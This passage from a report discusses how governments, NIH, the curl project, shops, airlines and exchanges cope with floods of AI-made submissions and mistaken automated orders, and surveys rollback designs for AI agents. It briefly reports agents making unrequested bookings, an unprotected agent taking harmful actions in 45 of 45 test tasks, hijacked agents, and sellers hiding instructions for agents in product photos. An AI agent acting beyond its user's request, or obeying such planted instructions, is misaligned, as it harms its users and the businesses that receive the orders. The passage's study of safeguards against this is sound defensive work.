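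Structured forms are better at controlling length, but they suit some services more than others. A benefits office can collect income in a single field, while a tenant explaining why her flat is dangerous may need several paragraphs. If the form has no room for them, she could have to leave out the most important fact.

Larger redesigns need upfront funding, cooperation between agencies and often new laws, and projects such as central registers can take years or decades. An office whose inbox has doubled since last year can't wait that long, which is why Schmitz and his co-authors expect many governments to add friction. Temporary friction would be easier to defend if the office set an end date and kept a telephone or paper route open, though agents and firms might move to that route too.

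Governments could also pay some benefits automatically to eligible people, as TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services*, written with Schmitz, suggests. People would then have no form to fill in and no reason to use an agent. But the government would have to pay everyone who qualifies, and many budgets assume that some people never apply. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. If agents or automatic payments bring in everyone else, the government must find more money or cut what each person receives, however fast it processes claims.

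England's Housing Ombudsman, which handles complaints from social housing tenants, has paid for extra capacity without charging the people who complain. It investigated 6,380 complaints in the year to March 2025, up from 1,111 five years earlier, according to the BBC's *Social housing complaints soar as watchdog warns of 'simmering anger'*. The ombudsman, Richard Blakeway, said repairs were the biggest cause. Housing Today's *Housing Ombudsman case determinations up 30% on last year* reports that the office upheld roughly 85% of the cases it investigated in 2024–25. Those cases had already passed initial checks, so the rate for all complaints tenants submit is probably lower. Still, a fee that halved the number of investigated cases would almost certainly have turned away many tenants with valid complaints.

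Landlords fund the Housing Ombudsman through an annual charge, which is rising from £8.03 to £9.64 per home in 2026–27 (Housing Ombudsman, 2026). The office aims to resolve 80% of cases within 12 months and all of them within 18, so even with the extra money, a tenant with a leaking roof may wait a year. It is also exploring charges that reward landlords for handling complaints well, which would give them a reason to fix the roof before the tenant complains to it. The CFPB could charge credit reporting companies in a similar way if the law allowed it, although a fair charge would have to exclude fraudulent complaints. A benefits office has no company to charge, so taxpayers would have to fund its extra staff.

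## Caps and removed rewards: NIH grants and the curl bug bounty

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research, and curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. NIH and the curl project both received more submissions than their reviewers could comfortably read, and both responded with measures that don't require anyone to detect AI. In 2025 NIH limited how many grant applications each researcher may lead, and in early 2026 the curl project stopped paying people who reported security flaws.

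### Six applications a year

Since the 25 September 2025 deadline, NIH has accepted at most six applications per calendar year from any one lead investigator. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. According to notice NOT-OD-25-132 (NIH, 2025), the agency set the limit because AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single one of its three annual rounds.

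NIH can enforce this cap easily because every application names its leaders. An application doesn't count toward the cap for other team members, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026). A laboratory whose leader has reached the cap could therefore submit a seventh application under a colleague who hasn't.

An application with several leaders counts toward each leader's cap. That probably explains the complaint in *Science* magazine that the policy would "squash collaborations like bugs". *Science* also described sending many applications as a "survival strategy" for researchers. Minding the Campus' *NIH’s New Rules Try to Curb Tech Abuses* (2025) repeats these objections mockingly.

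The cap affects few people directly. Only 1.3% of applicants sent more than six applications in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025).

### Record numbers under the cap

The first round under the cap, which NIH reviewed for May 2026, drew a record 33,640 applications. By September, more than 35,000 were under review for the January 2027 round, and some small-business applications were still to come, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026).

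A cap that affects 1.3% of applicants can't do much about a rise in applications from everyone else. Out of 1,000 applicants, 13 would be over the limit of six. If each of them had sent ten applications, the cap would remove 52. If one in ten of the other 987 sent one more application than last year, that would add about 99.

The increase could have causes other than AI. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows that NIH made fewer awards in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024, and fewer again in 2026. Researchers who need a grant to keep their staff may respond by applying more often. If each application has a chance *p* of success, the chance of winning at least one grant from *n* applications is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 20%, a researcher who sends four applications has a 59% chance of at least one grant. If *p* falls to 12%, she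 needs seven applications for the same chance, but NIH allows only six.

NIH review panels now discuss 30–35% of applications in most meetings, down from about half. *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Jacobson, 2026) explains that NIH introduced this as an emergency measure after a 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025 left more than 32,000 applications waiting. NIH has kept the measure because of the number of new applications. Three reviewers still write a critique of each application, and NIH forbids them to use AI for it, so reviewing has not become faster as writing applications has.

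### The rule on AI-written applications

Another rule in the same notice does depend on detecting AI use. NIH will not consider an application to be the applicant's original ideas if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. The notice allows AI for "limited aspects" of the preparation but doesn't define "substantially".

NIH relies on detection software to find such applications. If it detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity as possible misconduct, refuse to cover costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. Universities add their own checks. For example, the University of California, San Francisco, requires investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop the application, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

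Applicants have a reason to use more AI than this rule allows. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) analysed funded and unfunded proposals from two large American universities, with start dates from 2023 to 2025. NIH proposals with more signs of AI writing were more likely to win funding, even when compared with others by the same investigator. There was no significant association at the National Science Foundation. The result doesn't prove that AI made the NIH proposals better, and most of them probably predate the rule. But if AI does help, an applicant who obeys the rule is at a disadvantage against one who signs the certificate and uses AI anyway.

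### curl's bug bounty

Phones, cars and televisions use curl, and its developers estimate that it has about thirty billion installations. Its security team has seven members. From 2019 the project paid a bounty for genuine security flaws reported through the website HackerOne. Curl's founder, Stenberg (2025), wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that the project had paid just over $90,000 for 81 flaws by July 2025, or about $1,100 each.

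By then about a fifth of the reports were "AI slop", plausible descriptions of flaws that did not exist. Each report took up three or four people for anything from half an hour to three hours, and some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. The share of reports that turned out to be genuine has gone down and up again:

| Period | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|
| First year of the bounty, 2019–20 | 6 of 112 (5%) |
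| 2024 | about 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | about 5% |
| Spring 2026, after the bounty ended | 15–16% |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | 5 of 45 (11%) |

According to Stenberg's reporting at the time, the bounty's first year was no better than early 2025, and both periods averaged about two reports a week, so worthless reports were not new. I suspect the AI-written ones were harder to dismiss, because a long, fluent report looks as if it deserves a careful reading.

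In May 2025 curl began asking reporters whether they had used AI. *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that Stenberg also threatened to ban anyone who sent slop, but the slop continued. A banned reporter could open a new account the next week. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score for a bad report, but that meant little to someone who had just joined. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* records that the project later warned it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time. Refusing all AI-assisted reports would have been a mistake, because Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to fixes.

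He also considered charging a fee that curl would refund for a proper report. He expected it to slow the flood of reports but thought it hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money. At the end of January 2026, curl ended the bounty instead and moved its reports to GitHub, a site for sharing code. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that GitHub handled private security reports badly, so the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

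### More reports, and better ones

The low-quality reports stopped, but curl kept receiving others. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that nearly every report now involved AI and that most were very good. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, about double the rate of 2025. By November, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had paid for in its first six years.

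Better AI tools are a more likely cause of the improved quality than the end of the bounty. When Stenberg informally polled other maintainers, people from more than 20 projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend, and the better tools reached all of these projects at about the same time. Ending the payments may still have driven away some people hoping for easy money.

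Good reports also take more work than bad ones. For a real flaw, the team has to write a fix, work out which versions have the flaw and publish an advisory. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his days on reports and says his wife worried about his hours for the first time.

In July the curl project stopped accepting security reports, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) says he received one report by private email and ignored it. The maintainers rested and worked on neglected features, but the closure only postponed the problem. The release on 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

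Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where volunteers can help assess and fix them. This spreads the work among more people but doesn't reduce it. It also gives attackers a little longer to use a flaw before a fixed version comes out, a risk Stenberg accepts for these less serious flaws.

### When a report is worth sending

The rule for benefit applications, *pB* > *c*, also works for bug reports, if *p* is the chance that the flaw is real, *B* the bounty and *c* the cost of finding and reporting it. With a deposit *D* that the project returns only for a valid report, the condition becomes

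*pB* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*D*

Suppose two people send reports to a program that pays $1,000 for each valid one, close to curl's average reward. One is a careful researcher who finds eight possible flaws a year and spends $200 worth of time on each, and half of the flaws are real. The other is a mass sender who spends $1 on each of 200 AI-written reports, 1% of which are valid.

| Measure | Careful sender: average gain per report | Reports sent | Mass sender: average gain per report | Reports sent |
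|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | 8 | $9 | 200 |
| Cap of six a year | $300 | 6 | $9 | 6 |
| $50 refundable deposit | $275 | 8 | −$40.50 | 0 |
| Reward cut to $300 | −$50 | 0 | $2 | 200 |

The mass sender gains from his 200 reports because the team does the reading. If three people each spend half an hour on every report, the team spends 300 hours and finds two real flaws.

Lowering the reward drives away the careful researcher before the mass sender, since she stops submitting once it falls below $400 and he continues until it falls below $100. A deposit works much better because the careful researcher loses it only half the time, while the mass sender almost always does. Any deposit above about $9 deters him, but she would accept one of almost $600.

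Removing the reward completely should stop both of them, if money is all they want. Reports to curl doubled, so many senders must have wanted something else. Some want to help, and others may want public credit for a flaw with an official identification number, known as a CVE. In February 2026, after the bounty had ended, curl refused to issue a CVE to one reporter, who appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles disputes about these numbers. The reporter lost the appeal in June.

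AI has also made careful work cheaper. If an attempt to find and write up a flaw costs $5 and has a 15% chance of success, it is worthwhile for anyone who values the credit at more than $33 ($5 ÷ 0.15).

### Good submissions that never arrive

NIH's cap excludes good applications from researchers who have already submitted six that year. The loss is smaller if researchers drop their weakest idea, but they can't always know in January which funding opportunities will appear in autumn. Renewals and resubmissions also count toward the cap, so a researcher with one grant to renew and two rejected applications to revise can submit only three new ideas.

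If curl set a cap of six reports, the careful researcher in the example would hold back two, and on average one of those would describe a real flaw. The mass sender could open 34 accounts and still send all 200 of his reports. This would be much harder at NIH, where he would need 34 researchers willing to put their names on his applications.

A deposit is hard on beginners, who are wrong more often, and on anyone without a bank card. Refunding it only for confirmed vulnerabilities would also penalize people who report ordinary bugs, which are worth fixing but are not security flaws. About 43% of the reports curl received in 2026 described such bugs. Refunding the deposit for any genuine bug would be fairer and would still deter people who invent flaws.

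Stenberg expected that ending payment would drive away some skilled professionals. Nobody can count the flaws they would have reported, and the 81 confirmed in 2026 don't show that nothing was missed. Many of the flaws that AI tools find are minor. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, often ones no user had run into.

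In September, the same service had found a much worse flaw, which in rare conditions could have let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of somebody uploading a file with curl. It was one of only three flaws the project has rated high severity since 2021. Anthropic reported it on 15 September without a bounty, and curl confirmed it within hours. If Anthropic had found it on 2 July, the reporting form would have been closed for another month.

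## Cancellation rights and cancelled trades

Caps and deposits can reduce the number of bad submissions, but a shopper whose AI agent has already ordered the wrong shoes needs a way to cancel the order. Online shops in the European Union and airlines in the United States must offer one, and American stock exchanges cancel some trades that computers make by mistake. Most of these rules are older than today's AI agents, and some help far more than others when the agent made the error.

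### Fourteen days to return a purchase

The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive (*Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2011) lets consumers withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the 14 days begin when the parcel arrives. Buyers get their money back, including the standard delivery charge, but usually pay to return the goods.

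This right suits purchases made by agents. Because the buyer needs no reason to cancel, nobody has to find out whether she, her agent or a misleading product page caused the mistake. It also helps that the period for goods starts at delivery, since she may miss an order confirmation in an inbox that her agent sorts but will probably notice a box of shoes in the wrong size. For services, the period usually starts when the contract is made, so the deadline for cancelling an unwanted subscription with a free first month could pass before she sees a charge.

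Since 19 June 2026, online traders have also had to provide a withdrawal button. The button starts a two-step process that should make leaving a contract as easy as entering it, according to De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. The legal text, in Better Regulation's *Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023), requires a label such as "withdraw from contract here" and a button that works throughout the withdrawal period. Each member state must write the rule into its own law, and Belgium had not done so shortly before the deadline, according to Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops*.

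An agent can use the button to undo its own purchase, but it can also press it by mistake. The directive gives the buyer no right to cancel a withdrawal, so if her agent mistakenly sends back the last pair in her size, the shop can sell it to someone else.

The right also has many exceptions. The European Union excludes goods made to the buyer's specifications and anything whose price follows a financial market. The directive's chapter *Consumer Information and Right of Withdrawal for Distance and Off-Premises Contracts* also excludes hotel rooms, car hire, catering and leisure activities booked for a specific date. The directive doesn't apply to healthcare, so it would not help a patient whose agent booked a check-up for the wrong day.

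According to *Are there any exceptions to the Cooling-off Rule?*, dated bookings are excluded because the trader sets aside capacity that may be hard to fill again. Suppose a hotel has a 90% chance of reselling a €100 room if the guest cancels a month ahead, but only a 20% chance the day before. The early cancellation costs the hotel €10 on average and the late one €80. This difference is a fair reason not to give every guest the same 14 days to cancel. But the exclusion leaves buyers unprotected on the purchases where a wrong date, an easy mistake for an agent to make, does the most damage.

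### Twenty-four hours to cancel a flight

The American rule for flights handles this problem better. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, an airline must either hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment or let the passenger cancel without penalty for at least 24 hours after booking. The rule applies only to bookings made a week or more before departure, so the airline has time to resell the seat.

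If nobody notices a mistaken booking, a held reservation lapses unless the traveller pays, while a ticket with a right to cancel stands. American Airlines was the only major US carrier that offered the hold instead of cancellation. Consumerist reports that this caused costly confusion for some travellers and that the airline decided to switch to cancellation. For a flight that an agent booked without being asked, the hold would have been safer, as long as the agent could not also pay.

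The 24 hours start when the booking is made, even if the traveller learns of it later. If her agent books the wrong weekend at 11 p.m. on Friday, she has until 11 p.m. on Saturday to notice and cancel. The airline could help by texting her the dates. The US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013) addresses airlines, so if the agent books through a travel website, she may have only the cancellation terms that website offers.

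### When the buyer's own agent makes the mistake

Under Article 11 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive, a website must give consumers a way to find and correct input errors before they order. Many shops do this with a page that shows the basket and the total. An AI agent can click through that page in a second without any person reading it, and the shop has still met its duty.

American law has a related rule in section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has adopted this model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Arizona's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", such as a shop's checkout software. The protection applies only if the software gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. When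 she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the shop that she did not intend to be bound. She must also take reasonable steps to return the goods, and she must not have used or benefited from them.

Suppose a shopper types 11 packs of kitchen roll instead of one, and the website ships them without first showing her a summary of the order. She can send them back unopened and owe nothing. If the website had shown her the quantity and asked her to confirm it, she could not rely on section 10.

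It gives very little help to someone whose own agent typed the 11, because the error must be one "made by the individual". The Act's official comments treat a software mistake as a system error and mostly leave it to the general law of mistake, which excuses one side's mistake only in narrow circumstances. She could argue that the agent is her tool, as the Ninth Circuit said of Perplexity's Assistant, so its error counts as hers. But she would probably still lose if the shop showed the agent a summary page.

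She also can't get out of the contract by saying she never saw the order. Ohio's version of section 14, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

A legislature could change the test in section 10 to whether a person, not just her software, had a chance to correct the error. Shops would then have a reason to send the summary to the buyer's phone. But they would have to send it to every buyer, because they often can't tell which orders come from agents.

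### Orders the seller should have doubted

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. The text and official guide, published by UNCITRAL (2025), start from the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of what it does. Article 7 attributes the system's actions to that person, and an unexpected result alone does not change the attribution.

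Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes an exception. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

1. The system's user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If an agent orders size 9 shoes for a woman who wears size 8, the shop has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the order stands. If it orders 400 pairs for delivery to a flat, she has a much better case for not being bound by the order. The guide also applies Article 8 to interference by third parties. A seller who hid instructions to agents in a product photo would know that the buyer did not expect the resulting order, so he could not hold her to it.

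The first condition may become harder to meet as people learn what mistakes agents make. If everybody knows that agents sometimes confuse dates, a court could find that the user should have expected a wrong date. The guide lists information about how the system works among the factors that may matter, but notes that users may not understand it. An agent operator's published warnings could therefore weaken its customers' claims.

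Buyers and sellers can also agree on their own rules for errors. The draft *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) aims to provide standard terms for companies. The UNCITRAL guide gives the example of a trading platform that reverses erroneous transactions. Stock exchanges have done this for years, and they use numbers to decide what the other party should have known.

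### The trades of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the prices of many American shares collapsed within minutes and then recovered. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010) reports that Boston Beer fell from $56 to one cent and closed at $55.82. Some trades were made at a penny and others at $100,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that these trades were made at "stub quotes", prices that some professional traders post because they are required to quote, but never expect anyone to accept.

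After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period, according to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* puts the total at 20,761 trades in 326 securities. If a share had last traded at $100 before 2:40, a sale at $40 was cancelled, but a sale at $41 stood and the seller lost $59.

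The exchanges' rules already had lower thresholds but allowed them to pick a higher one. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010), an order from that September, criticises the 60% choice as unclear to investors and approves fixed thresholds in its place. In regular trading hours, for shares that no automatic trading pause has affected, they are:

| Stocks affected within five minutes | Smallest price error for cancellation |
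|---|---|
| 1–4, priced at $25 or less | 10% |
| 1–4, priced above $25 and up to $50 | 5% |
| 1–4, priced above $50 | 3% |
| 5–19 | 10% |
| 20 or more | 30% |

The exchanges must generally act within 30 minutes of detecting the error. They may depart from the thresholds because of a malfunction in their own systems, but not because of a malfunction in a customer's systems.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

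Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, had such a malfunction less than two years later. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed an eighth. An old program on that server did not detect when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders to the market. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

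Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades, but the SEC refused to go beyond the 2010 rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose to $14.76, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. The exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at or above $4.68, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*, so anyone who had sold to Knight below that price kept the money.

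The percentage threshold for cancelling trades had become easier to meet, since prices in a large event now needed to be only 30% off instead of 60%. Knight's main error was in the quantity, and most of its prices looked normal. The SEC mentions 37 stocks in which Knight made more than half the trades and the price moved by over 10%. Knight lost an average of about $115 on each of its four million trades, so the people on the other side had little reason to suspect a broken machine.

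A shop or clinic that checks only whether each order looks odd would miss an error like Knight's, so it also has to count orders as they arrive.

### What cancellation costs the other side

A cancelled trade can hurt somebody who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $20 during a crash and sells them a minute later at $50. The usual price is $56, so the exchange cancels her purchase and lets her sale stand. She now owes 1,000 shares she doesn't have and must buy them at $56, which turns her $30,000 profit into a $6,000 loss.

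Four firms that commented on the exchanges' 2010 proposal, including Knight, wanted the exchanges to correct the price of an erroneous trade instead of cancelling it, so that traders would not suddenly lose one side of a balanced position. Knight also preferred general principles to numerical thresholds, and such principles might have given it more room to argue in 2012.

Correcting an order could work outside the stock market too. If a guest booked the wrong weekend, a hotel could move her booking instead of refunding it, and keep her as a customer. The deadlines for cancelling differ so much because a shop can usually resell returned shoes, while traders make new trades that depend on earlier ones within seconds. A 14-day right to cancel would leave every trade uncertain for two weeks.

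A threshold set in advance lets the other party know which bargains might not last. It still has to trigger quickly, and somebody has to notice the error in time. Regulators later reduced the need for reversals by approving price bands that prevent trades too far from recent prices. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the limits as 5% for the largest shares and 10% for the rest, with wider limits at the start and end of the day. A shop could similarly refuse an order for more than ten packs of kitchen roll until the customer confirms it, so an honest bulk buyer would need to send one extra message.

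### Do cancellation rights make agents careless?

Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. If other traders had paid, Knight and its competitors would have had less reason to test their software. The same objection applies to letting shoppers return whatever their agents buy.

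Suppose an agent orders £60 shoes for a shopper and gets the size wrong 5% of the time. If it asks her first, the error rate falls to 1%, but answering takes 50p worth of her time. If she can't return the shoes, the question saves her £2.40 on average (4% of £60), so she wants the agent to ask. If she can return them for £5 in postage and trouble, the question saves her only 20p, so she would rather skip it. If the shop also loses £10 on each return, skipping the question costs the two of them a combined average of 75p per order, compared with 65p if the agent asks.

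The objection holds in this example, but only by 10p. If the shop could charge her its £10, the question would save her 60p and she would want it again. But EU law doesn't let a shop charge a consumer for withdrawing, and an American airline can't charge a penalty for cancelling within the 24 hours.

Knight's history supports the objection less than it first appears to. About ten years earlier, officials had voided its trades after it accidentally sold a million of its own shares, so it may have learned to expect rescue. But by 2012, the rules had made clear for almost two years that a customer's malfunction was no excuse. Knight still had no second technician to check the installation, and before the market opened nobody acted on 97 automated emails that mentioned the error. A firm that doesn't see a risk won't guard against it, however large the loss would be. From 2011 the SEC also required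 brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach the market, so it was not relying on the threat of loss alone. It later penalised Knight for lacking those controls.

Knight also ran the software that failed, so it could have prevented the loss it paid for. A shopper can't retrain her agent, and she may not be able to choose when it asks her questions. Taking away her right to return the shoes would punish her for the agent operator's design decision. A shop that can recognise an operator's orders by their signatures could instead charge the operator when its agents' return rate is much higher than other customers'. That would encourage the operator to make its agents ask questions, but it could also lead the operator to stop signing their orders to avoid the charge.

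## Holding a submission before it takes effect

A refund or a cancelled trade reverses an order that has already taken effect, and somebody else may have relied on that order by then. A receiving system can avoid much of the resulting harm by holding a submission before it takes effect. Database engineers worked out the main techniques decades ago, and since 2024 researchers have been adapting them to AI agents.

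### Three ways to book a trip

Suppose a patient needs to see a specialist in another city. Her agent has to book a 3:20 appointment, a train seat and a hotel room, and she wants either all three or none.

Conduktor's *Saga Pattern for Distributed Transactions* describes two-phase commit, in which a coordinator program asks every participant to prepare and, if all of them agree, tells them to commit. The clinic, the railway and the hotel would each lock what she needs and promise to supply it. If the hotel is full, the coordinator tells the other two to release their locks, and she owes nothing.

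A participant that has made this promise can't back out. If the agent crashes between the two phases, the clinic has to keep the 3:20 slot locked until the agent returns, which might be the next day. A bank can accept that risk between two of its own databases, but a clinic has no reason to let a stranger's software lock its calendar.

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses the problem of long transactions that hold up shorter ones. A saga splits a long job into smaller transactions, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. If a later step fails, the system runs compensating transactions for the earlier ones. The agent would book the appointment and the train, find the hotel full, then cancel the train and the appointment. Nothing stays locked between steps, but other people see each booking as soon as the agent makes it. Someone who wanted the 3:20 appointment may have found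 it taken while the agent was still trying hotels, and the railway may charge for the cancellation.

In try-confirm-cancel, each business reserves its part for a stated time, say 15 minutes. The agent then confirms all three reservations or cancels them, and if it stops responding, they expire. The agent can still end up with only some of the bookings. If the hotel's reservation expires at 9:50 and the clinic's at 10:00, an agent that confirms the clinic at 9:49 and reaches the hotel at 9:51 has the appointment but has lost the room.

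| Pattern | The 3:20 slot while the agent arranges the rest | If the agent disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | Locked | Stays locked until the coordinator returns |
| Saga | Booked | Stays booked unless somebody cancels it |
| Try-confirm-cancel | Reserved for 15 minutes | Becomes free when the time runs out |

Engineers designed these patterns for failures such as a full hotel or a crashed server. If the agent picks the wrong Thursday, every step succeeds, so none of the patterns detects the mistake. Try-confirm-cancel is still the most useful against an agent's mistakes, because the patient can check the booking between the reservation and the confirmation.

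### Retries that don't book twice

Sometimes the clinic records a booking but its reply gets lost. The agent sees an error and sends the form again, so the patient ends up with two appointments. An idempotency key prevents this. The agent attaches a unique value to the form and reuses it for every retry. The clinic stores the value with its reply, and if the value arrives again, it sends the stored reply instead of making another booking. A nonce in a signed request would instead make the server reject the retry, and the agent might never learn that the first attempt had worked.

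The clinic has to save the key and the booking in the same database transaction. If it saves the booking first and crashes before saving the key, the retry books a second slot. The clinic should also refuse a known key that arrives with a different date, since it can't tell which date the patient wanted.

An agent that runs on a language model may word the form differently after a restart and create a new key, so the clinic would treat the retry as a new booking. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the key from an identifier for the whole task and logging the model's outputs, so that a restart reuses them. This covers retries of one task, but separate runs would have separate identifiers, so keys would probably not have stopped Anthropic's test model from sending 19 visa applications in August.

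### Undoing actions from the agent's side

Most of the work on agents puts the undo mechanism in the software that runs the agent. In an early example, *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people can judge a result more easily than the code that will produce it, so an agent should act first and let its user keep or undo the outcome. With a database, GoEX can leave the transaction open until the user decides. With a web service, it looks up the opposite command or has the model write one, which Patil and colleagues acknowledge is not guaranteed to work. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limits what the agent can access, for example by letting it read mail but not send any.

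*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's work before it takes effect. It makes the agent's file changes in a private copy and holds the agent's outgoing messages in an outbox. It then examines the whole chain of steps, for instance to see whether a message to colleagues summarizes a log that contained a secret key. If the chain passes, Cordon releases the messages and saves the file changes. Otherwise it discards both.

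On 45 risky tasks, an agent without protection took the harmful action every time. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped it in 14 tasks, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. Chen and colleagues built the tasks around the multi-step risks that Cordon tracks, so the perfect score is little evidence that it would catch other mistakes. A booking for the wrong Thursday doesn't break a security policy, so Cordon would probably release it unless a person had to approve it. When people approved every transaction, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

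Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to discard local changes, but once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can only record what happened and help compensate for it.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the saga to agents. RAC logs every action, and if a task fails and can't be repaired, it runs the matching cancellations in reverse order. A booking service can itself publish which action cancels which, for example by listing "cancel flight" as the cancellation for "book flight". On complex problems, RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better in time and model usage than recovery planned by a language model.

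In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the researchers had set the third booking to fail. The agent then had to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4. Three runs are too few to compare the models, and newer ones may do better, but RAC did not reliably cancel the earlier bookings in these tests.

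Inefficient recovery can also burden the receiving system. In a scheduling test without limits on time or cost, the rival system SagaLLM replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it aborted. The services were simulated, but a real service would have had to process every request.

If RAC finds no way to reverse an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. This is reasonable for a command that prints text on a screen, but it would be wrong for the false tip in Philadelphia, because an agent that found no "withdraw tip" command would treat the tip as harmless.

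A more cautious approach is to block such actions in advance. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action by how well the agent could reverse it and refuses those that score too low. Average task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject area. Weaker models handling airline bookings gained most, while stronger models often did worse. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, so the results can't show whether blocking actions was worth the lost performance.

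Rollback is still rare in research on agents. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Although they searched specifically for rollback, they found any form of it in only 27 works, and none reported how often recovery from corrupted information succeeded or what resources it used. Ding and colleagues treat the counts as rough estimates and add that undoing effects outside the agent is rarer still.

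None of this software controls the clinic's calendar. It can delay sending a booking, at the risk that somebody else takes the slot, but once the booking is sent, the software can only request a cancellation. Some designs are explicit about this limit. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) promises to roll back or compensate only "recoverable effects", and *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, is not designed to repair an outside service's records. A reseller who wants all the Thursday slots also won't install an outbox that stops him, and many honest users won't know that outboxes exist.

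### What receiving systems could offer

Mraz and colleagues want outside services to take part in these transactions. A service would accept an identifier for the agent's task and be able to reverse every action linked to that task. New entries would be tentative until the agent confirmed them, or the service would offer a compensating action. Services would also state which operations are reversible and how, and provide lightweight copies of their data for agents to experiment on.

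The proposal would also let an agent attach a condition to its form, such as "book this only if the patient has no other appointment that week", and a clinic could use this feature soon. If a patient had asked two assistants to book the same check-up, the second booking would fail. Mraz and colleagues describe all this as a vision, and their experiments tested coding agents, not booking sites.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose a broader form of rollback, with shared systems for voiding or undoing agents' actions and a way for people to request it. A user could reverse what a hijacked agent had done. Administrators of a messaging channel could take down a malicious message before it infected more agents. Two strangers' agents could make a deal that a neutral monitor may reverse if one agent turns out to have manipulated the other.

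Banks already void fraudulent payments, but Chan and colleagues expect resistance to wider use of such reversals. Merchants can't predict demand well if the rate at which customers undo orders keeps changing, and somebody has to review the requests to undo them. Governments might have to step in, as the United States did when it gave cardholders the right to dispute fraudulent charges. A hold removes part of the merchants' problem, because a shop doesn't have to pack an order or count the sale until the hold ends.

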